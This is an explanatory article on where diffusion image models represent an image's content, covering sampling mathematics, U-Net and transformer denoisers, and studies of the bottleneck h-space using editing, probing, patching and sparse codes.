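# Compact and distributed representations in diffusion image models: how layers and timesteps share the work

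## How a diffusion model makes an image, and what "compact" and "distributed" mean

A diffusion image model makes a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly using one neural network, the denoiser, to remove some of that noise until an image is left. Each time the denoiser runs, every layer produces a new set of numbers, called activations, which depend on the picture in progress and the text prompt. The network's weights are also numbers, but they are fixed by training and stay the same for every picture. The layout, objects, colours and style that make one picture different from another are represented somewhere in the activations, but researchers disagree about where.

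A generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of image generator that diffusion models began to displace around 2020, computes the whole picture from one short list of numbers, so that list is the place to look for a representation of the image. A diffusion model has no obvious equivalent. Some researchers think one layer of the denoiser comes close. Others think layout, content and style belong to different layers at different stages of the denoising. Much of the disagreement depends on how the denoiser is built and on what counts as "holding" an image.

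### From picture to noise and back

Training starts from real pictures and spoils them. Take a clean image $x_0$, with each pixel value rescaled from the usual 0–255 to lie between −1 and 1, and draw noise $\epsilon$: an independent random number for every pixel, with mean 0 and variance 1. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that showed diffusion models could produce high-quality images, add the noise in $T = 1000$ small increments, or timesteps. The increments collapse into a single formula for the noisy image at timestep $t$:

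$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original picture remains at timestep $t$. It falls from almost 1 at $t=1$ to almost 0 at $t=1000$, where the picture is almost entirely noise. Generation goes from high $t$ to low $t$, so its "early" timesteps are the noisy ones, with large $t$, and its "late" timesteps are close to the finished image.

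The denoiser, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the timestep and returns an estimate of the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Each training step draws a picture, a timestep and some noise, mixes the picture and noise in proportions set by the timestep, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network's guess is closer to that noise. The objective contains no term that favours a summary of the picture in any layer, so any such summary is a by-product. The same network handles all 1000 timesteps, so any division of labour over time has to arise within a single set of weights.

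To generate, one starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works down. The clearest version of the loop comes from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, whose method goes by the initials DDIM. Each step first uses the noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ to guess the clean image, and then mixes that guess with the same estimated noise at the next, slightly lower noise level:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon$$

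The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a little randomness at every step, whereas DDIM adds none. DDIM can also skip timesteps, which makes it 10 to 50 times faster with the same trained network.

For example, a light grey pixel with a true value of 204 out of 255 rescales to $x_0 = 0.6$. At a timestep where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$, the two square roots are 0.6 and 0.8. If the noise drawn is $\epsilon = -0.5$, the noisy pixel is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.04$, a mid-grey that shows little of the original. If the denoiser predicts −0.4 instead of −0.5, the squared error is 0.01 and the implied clean pixel is $(-0.04 + 0.32)/0.6 \approx 0.467$. Moving to a level where $\bar\alpha = 0.64$ gives $0.8 \times 0.467 + 0.6 \times (-0.4) \approx 0.133$. The denoiser then runs again on this cleaner input. If it predicts −0.48, the implied clean pixel is $(0.133 + 0.288)/0.8 \approx 0.527$.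 If that is the last step, the pixel's final value is 195, slightly darker than the original 204.

Most models take far more than two passes, but they typically work the same way, making a rough guess at the whole image in the first step and revising it at each later one. The value −0.04 alone isn't enough to determine how much of it is noise, so the denoiser's layers must also use the surrounding pixels and the prompt to make the estimate.

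### The U-Net

According to *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all modern large-scale image and video generators work on a compressed version of the data instead of on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive, and that a denoiser working on pixels wastes computation on it. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that shrinks the image and a decoder network that restores it, and then ran the diffusion process entirely on the shrunken version. With a widely used autoencoder, a 256×256 colour image (196,608 numbers) becomes a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position (4,096 numbers).

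The denoiser in that work is a U-Net, the standard design until transformers displaced it. The first half, confusingly also called the encoder, passes the grid through convolutional layers and repeatedly halves its width and height, while the list of numbers at each position grows longer. The innermost layer is the bottleneck, and its activations are called h-space. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid back to the input's size and outputs the noise estimate. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (Schaerf, 2024) gives the usual size of h-space as 1280×8×8, or 81,920 numbers. A 512×512 picture compresses to 64×64×4 = 16,384 numbers, so the bottleneck has a smaller width and height than the noisy image that enters the network but holds five times as many numbers.

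An 8×8 grid is too coarse to record where each speck of noise lies. U-Nets avoid this problem with skip connections, which carry the activations of each encoder stage directly to the decoder stage with the same grid size. The decoder therefore uses both activations that passed through the bottleneck and activations that bypassed it.

The prompt enters by a different route. A separate, already trained text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token (a word or part of a word). At many points in the U-Net, a cross-attention layer lets the image draw on those vectors. Each position in the image grid yields a query vector, and each token yields a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares every query with every key, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and returns to each position the weighted average of the values:

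$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes SDXL Turbo, a model that needs only one to four steps. Its encoder, bottleneck and decoder contain eleven blocks with cross-attention, so the text enters at eleven points. Each block adds its result to its input. The added part, output minus input, is the block's residual update, and it is the natural thing to examine to see what one block contributes.

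Many models also run the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two estimates. This method, called classifier-free guidance, makes images follow the prompt more closely. Because the denoiser runs twice, each layer produces two sets of activations per timestep, and an experimenter who alters a layer has to decide which set to alter.

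### The diffusion transformer

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net with a plain stack of identical blocks. Its diffusion transformer, DiT, cuts the compressed image into small patches. A 32×32 grid cut into 2×2 patches gives 256 patches, and a linear layer turns each one into a vector called a token. In the largest model, each token has 1,152 numbers and the tokens pass through 28 blocks. In each block, self-attention lets every token use information from every other token, and then a small network processes each token separately. A final linear layer turns the tokens into patches of estimated noise. The timestep and the class label (such as "golden retriever") affect every block through scaling factors that are the same for all tokens.

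The grid stays the same size from the first block to the last, at 256 tokens of 1,152 numbers each, so no layer is the obvious place for a summary. The basic design also has no long skip connections, though some related designs do. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes one of these, U-ViT, which links shallow layers to deep ones much as a U-Net does. The same paper lists two ways of bringing in a text prompt. PixArt-α adds cross-attention, while MMDiT gives text and image tokens separate weights and runs attention over both together. Transformers have replaced U-Nets in most leading models, but much of the research on where a model represents an image's content dates from when U-Nets were standard and relies on a bottleneck.

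### What people call the latent space

The generator in a GAN turns a vector of random numbers, or code, into an image in one pass. In the basic design, the vector is the only input and the weights stay fixed, so two images can differ only if their vectors differ. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the code also determines the image. An encoder compresses each training image into a small code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code alone. To make a new image, the model decodes a newly drawn code. According to Schaerf, the most common size for a GAN's code is around 512 numbers, though some models add a little randomness. The space of all such codes is the original "latent space".

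With diffusion models the term has spread to at least four things. The sizes in the table are for a 512×512 picture.

| What goes by the name | Size | How many per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 64×64×4 = 16,384 numbers | One |
| Text embedding | One vector per token | One set |
| The autoencoder's compressed image | 64×64×4 = 16,384 numbers | One, when denoising ends |
| Activations of the denoiser: U-Net bottleneck | 1280×8×8 = 81,920 numbers | One per timestep |
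| Activations of the denoiser: one block of the largest DiT | 1,024×1,152 = 1,179,648 numbers | One per block per timestep |

A separate network produces the text embedding. The compressed image determines the final picture, since the decoder needs no other input, but it is the picture in reduced form. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, compares decoding it to decompressing a JPEG. The "latent" in "latent diffusion" refers to this compressed image, not to anything inside the denoiser.

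The starting noise does not determine the final image under the original sampler, which adds fresh randomness at every step. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) concludes that "no single 'latent space' exists" for that sampler. With deterministic DDIM, the same noise always produces the same image if the prompt and weights are fixed. Song and colleagues also found that one starting noise gives images with similar high-level features whether the sampler takes few steps or many. The noise is exactly as large as the thing the model denoises, and although it identifies the image under DDIM, nothing guarantees that any part of it corresponds to a face or a colour.

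### Compact and distributed

Here, a compact representation is one small set of activations that by itself determines all or nearly all of an image's content, such as a GAN's code. A diffusion model's starting noise does not qualify, because it is not small in the relevant sense and is an input rather than something the denoiser computes. A representation is distributed if the content can be recovered only from several layers or timesteps together. This distinction follows Schaerf's 2025 essay, which separates "synthesis in a strict sense", where one space holds a near-complete representation of the output, from synthesis "in a broad sense", where only the elements taken together do.

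"Distributed" can be confusing because it also has an older meaning, in which a concept is spread across many units of a network instead of having its own unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces this meaning to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. A GAN's code is distributed in this sense too, since no single one of its 512 numbers has to represent "smiling", but it is still compact because all 512 are in one place.

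### Readable, causal, sufficient

The claim that a layer "contains" the image can mean three different things. Suppose the layer is the bottleneck, and the model makes two pictures from the same starting noise, one for the prompt "a dog on a beach" and one for "a cat on a beach".

The animal is readable from the bottleneck if someone can tell from the bottleneck's activations alone which run they came from. The bottleneck is causal for the animal if changing its activations changes the animal in the output. It is sufficient if its activations alone determine the picture. In that case, copying them from the dog run into the cat run produces the dog picture, even with the skip connections, the prompt and every other layer left as they were.

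A layer can easily have one of these properties without the others. If it carries information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, the animal is readable there but not causal. A layer can also be causal but far from sufficient, as when the dog appears only if the bottleneck and the skip connections both carry it. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because overwriting the bottleneck may change nothing if the skip connections carry a second copy of the same information.

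Sufficiency also doesn't make a representation compact. In a basic diffusion transformer, later blocks receive the image only through the previous block's tokens, so replacing all the tokens after any one block must change that step's noise estimate to match. This follows from the wiring and would hold however the network divided its work. In a U-Net, skip connections also carry image information around the bottleneck, so the wiring doesn't guarantee that the bottleneck is sufficient, and finding that it is would reveal something about how the network divides its work.

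An experimenter who overwrites the bottleneck at each of 50 timesteps supplies 50 × 81,920 numbers, or about four million. If the dog picture then appears, the bottleneck is sufficient over the whole run, but this is a weaker finding than showing that one small code, supplied once, determines the picture.

### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests whether information can be read from a layer's activations. The researcher collects activations $h$ from one layer for many images with known labels, and trains a small classifier, often just a linear function $Wh + b$ followed by a softmax, to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. However, a powerful probe may compute the label from faint cues, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with the same probes trained on random labels. If a probe does nearly as well on random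 labels, its accuracy on the real ones is little evidence about the layer. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that a simple classifier cannot use. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal experiments.

Activation patching is such an experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure for language models in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and it applies directly to diffusion models. The experimenter runs the model on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a second input while overwriting a chosen layer with the saved values, and sees how the output changes. Patching detects only what differs between the two runs. In the dog and cat example, both runs share the beach and the starting noise, so even if patching produced a perfect dog, it would not show that the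 bottleneck holds the beach. Heimersheim and Nanda also use "sufficient" more narrowly than the sense above, for a patch that restores one particular behaviour, and they call the two directions of patching "denoising" and "noising", terms unrelated to diffusion here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the imported activations may not fit the rest of the run. A ruined image shows that the layer matters, but not much about what it carries.

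Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty, which is that individual activations rarely mean anything on their own. An SAE rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary $\mathbf f_1, \dots, \mathbf f_n$:

$$s = \sigma\big(W^{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\big), \qquad h \approx b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{\rho=1}^{n} s_\rho\,\mathbf f_\rho$$

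The coefficients $s_\rho$ give the strength of each feature, and most of them are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$, where $\hat h$ is the sum on the right. To keep the coefficients sparse, training either adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1$ on their total size or keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Surkov and colleagues use the second method in SDXL Turbo. Their best SAEs represent the residual update at each grid position, a vector of 1,280 numbers, with at most 160 features from a dictionary of 5,120. A researcher can look at which images activate a feature, and can add $\mathbf f_\rho$ to the update to see how the picture changes.

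The dictionary is not unique, though. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features reappear, and the frequent, clear ones are the most stable. An SAE trained on one block's residual update also describes only what that block adds, so it leaves out earlier content that passes through unchanged.

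## The view that one layer holds a compact representation

If a diffusion model has a compact representation, it is most likely in the U-Net's bottleneck, where the grid is smallest. Two lines of research support this view. In one, researchers edit images by adding vectors to the bottleneck's activations, known as h-space, and find that the same vector makes many different faces smile, much as a direction in a GAN's latent code would. In the other, researchers average the bottleneck's activations down to 512 numbers and use them to generate pictures that closely resemble the original.

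### Shifting the bottleneck

In a GAN, a direction in the code that adds a smile to one face usually adds a smile to others. Editing a real photograph is harder, because it is difficult to find the code that reproduces the photograph, and the reconstruction often changes the person's appearance. DDIM adds no randomness, so one can run it backwards from a photograph to a starting noise that regenerates the photograph almost perfectly. But changing that noise directly tends to distort the picture.

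Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for a place inside the denoiser where they could make GAN-style edits to images that DDIM can reproduce. They used existing U-Nets for faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, without changing the weights. These models work directly on pixels and take no prompt. The bottleneck of the U-Net they describe is an 8×8 grid with 512 numbers at each position, or 32,768 in total, a sixth as many as in the 256×256 colour image.

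Their edit adds an offset $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck's activations. A DDIM step computes two terms from the noise estimate: $P_t$, the clean-image guess written $\hat x_0$ earlier, and $D_t$, the noise that the sampler puts back. Kwon and colleagues let the offset affect only the first:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t(\tilde\epsilon) + D_t(\hat\epsilon)$$

Each step of this "asymmetric reverse process", or Asyrp, goes as follows:

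1. Run the denoiser on $x_t$ as usual to get the noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$.
2. Run it again on the same $x_t$, but add $\Delta h_t$ at the bottleneck, to get a second estimate $\tilde\epsilon$. The skip connections carry the same values in both runs, so any difference comes from the bottleneck.
3. Compute the clean-image guess from $\tilde\epsilon$.
4. Mix that guess with the unaltered noise $\hat\epsilon$ at the next noise level.

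The reason for the asymmetry is that the two terms pull in opposite directions. Suppose the offset changes the noise estimate by $\Delta\epsilon$. If the sampler used the changed estimate in both terms, the next image would change by

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

The first part in the brackets puts the extra noise back, and the second takes it out. With 1,000 timesteps, $\bar\alpha$ hardly changes from one timestep to the next, so the parts nearly cancel. If $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.363$, for example, the parts are 0.798 and 0.803, so the change is only $-0.005\,\Delta\epsilon$. Shifting the clean-image term alone gives $-0.803\,\Delta\epsilon$, about 150 times as much.

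Other researchers disagree about whether shifting both terms has any real effect. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) also reports a negligible change. But in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) shifted both terms in all their main experiments and still edited faces successfully. In their comparison, the asymmetric rule, which shifts only one term, only amplified an edit, and shifting both terms by a larger offset gave very similar pictures.

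The formula is consistent with this, because it covers a single step and the changes that remain after each step can add up. If $\Delta\epsilon$ stays constant while $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.36 to 0.64, and we ignore how the changing image affects the denoiser's output, the total change is $-0.467\,\Delta\epsilon$, whether the sampler takes one step or a hundred. The asymmetric rule therefore seems convenient but not necessary for editing, and it takes a lot of extra computation because it runs the denoiser twice per step. The edits by Haas and colleagues also provide clearer evidence about the bottleneck, because they leave the sampler unchanged.

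To find the offset for a smile, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a separate network that turns images and captions into vectors in one shared space. They took the difference between CLIP's vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and the difference between its vectors for the edited and unedited clean-image guesses. Training adjusts the offset until these two differences point the same way, with a penalty on pixel changes to preserve the rest of the face. In most experiments, a small two-layer network computes the offset from the current bottleneck activations and the timestep. Training this network took 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

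The offset applies only to the early part of the run. For a smile, it stops at timestep 513, counting down from 1,000. Ordinary DDIM then continues to timestep 167, and the last steps add some fresh noise, which improves fine detail. Larger changes need the offset for longer. Turning a photo into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait keeps it on until timestep 321. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still starts from the same three stages.

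### Four properties of h-space

Kwon and colleagues claim that four properties of h-space make it resemble a GAN's latent space. For comparison, they added offsets directly to the noise estimate, which they call ε-space, under the same asymmetric rule.

Homogeneity means that one offset has the same effect on different images. An offset optimised to make one face smile also made other faces smile, and so did the average of the offsets for 20 images. An offset optimised in ε-space on one image distorted the others.

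Linearity means that scaling an offset scales the change. Half the smile offset gives a fainter smile, and a negative multiple removes a smile, although training never included negative multiples. Adding the offsets for "young" and "sad" gives a face that is both.

The robustness claim is that arbitrary movements in h-space still produce realistic pictures. A random h-space offset as large as the smile offset changed the image slightly, and one three times as large produced varied but still realistic changes. Random offsets in ε-space ruined the picture. But Haas and colleagues found that in their face model, random directions in h-space did little at small scales and quickly degraded the image at larger ones.

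Whether the representation is compact depends most on its consistency across timesteps. Replacing the bottleneck's activations over a whole run takes millions of numbers, but Kwon and colleagues averaged the smile offset over images and timesteps into a single vector of 32,768 numbers. Adding that vector throughout the editing period produced nearly the same smile as the unaveraged offsets, so one vector can specify the smile for the whole run. The vector specifies only the change, and the rest of the face still comes from the existing activations and noise.

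The consistency is also approximate. The offset for a given timestep moves further from the overall average as denoising proceeds. The average vector sometimes altered details such as hair and was less reliable for targets outside the training data, such as turning a photographed face into a Pixar character. Kwon and colleagues suggest that h-space becomes less consistent towards the end of the run, since these larger changes need a longer editing period.

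Most of the evidence for the four properties is example pictures that readers have to judge by eye. The paper also includes a study in which 80 people compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole denoiser for each attribute. Participants preferred Asyrp overall in 95% of comparisons for ordinary facial expressions, 77% for churches, and 63% for faces turned into something outside the training data. The study shows that Asyrp edits well, but it could do so even if the layer it uses were not the only one that carries the attribute.

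Kwon and colleagues tested this more directly by training offsets at other layers of the U-Net, where the bottleneck is the eighth layer. Offsets at the first six layers had hardly any visible effect. The seventh and ninth layers gave the desired changes, but only with careful tuning of the training settings, and layers after the ninth produced severe artefacts. So the bottleneck is the best place to edit, although its immediate neighbours also work. The first six layers may still hold the relevant information, but in a form that a simple added offset can't change cleanly.

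Kwon and colleagues also note that Asyrp mostly changes the main object and seldom affects the overall style or peripheral objects, whereas a GAN's code determines the background as well as the face. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, went beyond single attributes and used h-space to inject the content of one image into another. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that, in a latent diffusion model, the bottleneck activations for different artists' work form separate clusters at all the noise levels tested. Style can therefore be identified from that model's bottleneck activations, but those activations don't necessarily determine the style of the image.

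### Directions without text

Haas and colleagues found directions in the bottleneck of a face model in three ways, none of which used CLIP. That bottleneck is the same size as the one Kwon and colleagues studied. The result makes it less likely that Kwon and colleagues imposed the smile on h-space, instead of finding it there, when they trained their offsets to satisfy CLIP.

The simplest method was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers generated many random faces, saved the bottleneck activations at every timestep, and ran the analysis separately for each timestep. The main components corresponded to pose, gender, age and smiling, while random directions of the same length had no such clear effects. Neither the model nor the analysis used labels for these attributes, so the components reflect how the bottleneck's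 activations naturally vary from face to face.

Principal components mostly capture changes to the whole face. To find local ones, Haas and colleagues asked which small changes to the bottleneck would most change the noise estimate for one particular image. The relevant object is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each bottleneck number changes:

$$J_t = \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

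The directions the researchers wanted are the leading right singular vectors of the matrix $J_t$. For a 256×256 image this matrix would have more than six billion entries, so they never computed it in full. They started with random vectors and repeatedly multiplied them by $J_t^\top J_t$, which turns them towards the leading directions. They computed each product by automatic differentiation, without storing the matrix. Some of the directions they found opened and closed the eyes or mouth, and others raised the eyebrows. A direction found on one face usually had a similar effect on others. They could also mask the output to one region, such as the eyes, and look for directions that change that region most.

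The third method uses labels. Haas and colleagues generated faces, scored them with an existing attribute classifier, and picked the clearest examples with and without a given attribute. The direction is the average difference between their bottleneck activations:

$$\mathbf v = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\mathbf q_i^+ - \mathbf q_i^-\right)$$

Here $\mathbf q_i^+$ comes from a face with the attribute and $\mathbf q_i^-$ from one without it. The difference between one smiling and one non-smiling person was enough to add a smile to a third. In h-space, the smile direction became stable after a few labelled examples. The same formula also works on the starting noise, but it needed more than 200 examples to give a similar result. Both partly determine the image, but h-space represents the smile in a much simpler form.

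The directions often affect more than one attribute. Glasses are more common on older people in the training data, for example, so adding glasses can also make a face look older. Haas and colleagues borrowed a remedy from work on GANs, which is to subtract from one direction its overlap with another:

$$\mathbf v_{1\perp 2} = \mathbf v_1 - \frac{\langle \mathbf v_1, \mathbf v_2\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf v_2\rVert^2}\,\mathbf v_2$$

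They then edited 100 random faces and used CLIP to measure how much each attribute changed, repeating the experiment ten times. These are the average changes from adding glasses:

| Direction used | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| After removing the overlaps | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The original "glasses" direction changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. The correction made glasses the largest effect but also more than doubled the effect on hats. *FluxSpace* (2025) argues more generally that bottleneck representations can be "highly entangled" and may not allow fine control. Entanglement is a problem for editing, but it matters less for whether the representation is compact, because a GAN's code can be entangled in the same way and still determine the whole picture.

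A swap experiment by Haas and colleagues is stronger evidence against the strong version of the view. They generated two faces, then swapped the bottleneck activations at every timestep while leaving each run's noise unchanged. High-level features such as gender moved with the activations, but the backgrounds did not. They conclude that h-space determines most of the high-level content but is "not a complete latent representation". In the terms of the previous section, this bottleneck is causal for features such as gender but not sufficient for the whole picture. In other experiments, swaps at the bottleneck have had even less effect.

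The method also worked best on faces. When Haas and colleagues looked for directions without labels in models of churches and bedrooms, the directions they found had varied effects on the images but were harder to interpret. One likely reason is that the face photographs are aligned, with the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place, while churches have no common layout. An offset in h-space has separate values for each of the 64 grid positions, so a fixed offset can reliably change a mouth only if mouths appear at similar positions.

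### From the noisy image to the bottleneck

Haas and colleagues looked at how the bottleneck affects the output. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, looked at the other half of the path, from the noisy image to the bottleneck. They asked which small changes to $x_t$ move the bottleneck's activations most. The Jacobian is now $J = \partial h_t / \partial x_t$, and its singular vectors come in pairs:

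$$J\mathbf v_i = \lambda_i\,\mathbf u_i$$

The vector $\mathbf v_i$ is a change to the noisy image, $\mathbf u_i$ is the direction in which h-space moves as a result, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of that movement relative to the change. Measuring changes to the image by their effect on the bottleneck is useful because pixel distance is a poor guide to content, especially in a noisy image. A change that alters the face can have the same total size in pixels as one that alters only the noise.

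To edit a photograph, Park and colleagues run DDIM backwards to the starting noise and then forwards to a chosen timestep, where they compute the leading directions. They change the noisy image once and let the sampler finish as usual. Simply adding $\mathbf v$ sometimes gave noisy results, so they used the denoiser's response to it:

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t + \mathbf v) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\right]$$

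The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. The method changed age, gender, species, texture and expression without any training or labels. Edits at the first timestep made coarse changes, such as a different species, while edits at 60% of the full noise schedule made finer changes, such as a different nose colour. The method also worked in Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model that takes text prompts. When Park and colleagues supplied the prompt "lion" while computing the directions, the leading directions all made the image more lion-like.

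The changes that move the bottleneck most are therefore often ones that people would recognise as meaningful. However, the experiment doesn't show that the bottleneck alone carries them, because Park and colleagues edit the noisy image itself, so the change also reaches the decoder through the skip connections. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the bottleneck. The two papers share authors, so the independent support for Kwon's findings comes mainly from Haas and colleagues.

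Some of Park and colleagues' results limit the claims of homogeneity and consistency. They compared the leading h-space directions of 15 images and found that the directions were most similar at the start of denoising and then diverged. A direction taken from one image worked well on others at the first timestep but poorly at 60% of the schedule. The directions stayed similar across timesteps in models trained on faces or flowers, but not in a model trained on ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

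This suggests that h-space is most like a GAN's code at early timesteps and for similar, well-aligned images. It could still be consistent with the single smile vector that Kwon and colleagues used up to about the halfway point. They searched for one vector that works across many images, and such a vector could exist even if each image's most sensitive directions are different.

Park and colleagues also treat h-space as nearly flat, so that one can add vectors and compare distances in the ordinary way. Later papers question this. In *FLUID*, Park, Shaheryar and colleagues (2025) report that the activations lie close to the surface of a sphere, so a straight-line edit cuts through its interior. They tried moving along the surface to replace a person's identity while keeping their age and gender. *RemEdit* (2026) likewise warns that adding an offset can cause artefacts. Both papers still edit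 h-space and disagree with the earlier work only about how to move within it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues have proposed an equivalent editing space for U-ViT, a transformer.

### A sparse code at the bottleneck

The editing experiments are mainly about changes to an image. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (later retitled), asked how much of the image itself they could recover from the bottleneck. They trained a fairly small U-Net, with about 13 million weights, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels. The network wasn't given labels, text or the noise level, so anything it learned about the pictures came from removing noise.

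The network has three encoder blocks, a middle block (the bottleneck), and three decoder blocks. Each block outputs channels, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Kadkhodaie and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions. For the middle block, this gives 512 numbers, compared with 12,288 in the picture. None of the averages can be negative, because the network sets negative activations to zero.

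Some location information survives averaging, even though averaging should keep only which patterns are present. The network pads the edges of its grids with zeros, and in deep layers the effect of this padding spreads far enough inwards to reveal roughly where large features are.

To see where the network separates the picture from the noise, Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured how sparse these averages are, meaning how few channels account for most of the activity. Older denoising methods suggest why sparsity should matter. They transform an image so that the picture is concentrated in a few large numbers while the noise is spread thinly over all of them, and then remove the small ones. The measure is the normalised participation ratio of a vector $\bar a$ with $d$ entries:

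$$\text{PR}(\bar a) = \frac{\left(\sum_i |\bar a_i|\right)^2}{d\,\sum_i \bar a_i^2}$$

The vectors $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(3,1,0,0)$ both have entries that sum to 4. For the first, the sum of squares is 4, so the ratio is $16/(4\times4) = 1$, the highest possible value. For the second, the sum of squares is 10, so the ratio is $16/(4\times10) = 0.4$. If a single entry held the whole sum, the ratio would be 0.25. A low ratio means that a few channels carry most of the activation.

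In each encoder block measured, the ratio rises from input to output, which means activity spreads over more channels. It falls from the middle block onwards. Kadkhodaie and colleagues infer that the encoder extracts patterns in preparation for denoising, while the middle and decoder blocks keep the channels that carry the picture and suppress those that carry noise. A typical image uses the equivalent of about 100 to 150 of the middle block's 512 channels.

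The decoder blocks also become sparser, but the middle block stands out for its stability. Kadkhodaie and colleagues added different amounts of noise to the same picture, averaged the resulting vectors over many random draws of the noise, and compared the averages. In the middle block, more noise mostly made the vector longer, and its direction changed less than in any other block. The same set of channels therefore describes the picture over much of the denoising process, as one would want from a compact representation. The exception is the very end, when almost no noise remains and the vector shrinks to nearly zero because the denoiser has almost nothing left to remove.

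The 512 channels fall roughly into two groups. Selective channels respond to a small fraction of images. One responds to rectangular lattices, another to birds on branches, and another to dogs' faces. A single photograph can activate several of them, such as one for people, one for repeating textures and one for left-right symmetry. Common channels respond to most images and are harder to interpret. They tend to have larger values and to be the most stable under noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues think these channels capture shared features such as brightness and the overall structure of a scene.

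Images with similar vectors also look alike. The nearest neighbours of a butterfly picture were other butterflies, and those of a tray of food were other collections of similar objects. Neighbours chosen by comparing pixels were far less alike in content. Kadkhodaie and colleagues grouped the vectors with a standard clustering algorithm. The clusters were well separated but only partly matched ImageNet's labels. The algorithm grouped dogs by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced. One cluster held various sea creatures against blue water, and another mixed athletes and dogs on grass. The algorithm reached similar groupings even when it started from the centres of the labelled categories.

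The code therefore seems to capture what the paper calls "the gist of the scene": its layout, textures and kinds of parts. This information is useful for removing noise from a photograph. For example, it helps to represent a dark shape in the middle of a green background, whether the shape is a spaniel or a footballer. But "content" here is different from the list of objects one might write in a caption.

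### Rebuilding an image from 512 numbers

Kadkhodaie and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from generating new images that match a target picture's vector. They start with random noise and alternate between two operations at each noise level. First, they run the sample through the encoder and middle block and compare its 512 averages with the target's. They adjust the sample's pixels to reduce the difference, and repeat until the two vectors match. Then they run the whole denoiser and remove a little noise, which makes the sample look more like a natural image.

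The results share the target's large-scale layout and many of its textures and details, although the details often appear in different places. Vectors that are far apart also reliably represent different-looking images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues took random pairs of vectors and measured how much the corresponding sets of possible images differed, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The ratio of this difference to the squared distance between the vectors varied by a factor of no more than 2.9.

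This comes closer than the editing experiments to showing a compact representation. The vector has 512 numbers, about the size of a typical GAN code, and it constrains the whole picture instead of a single attribute. But it only narrows the output to a set of similar images, whereas a GAN's code determines a single image.

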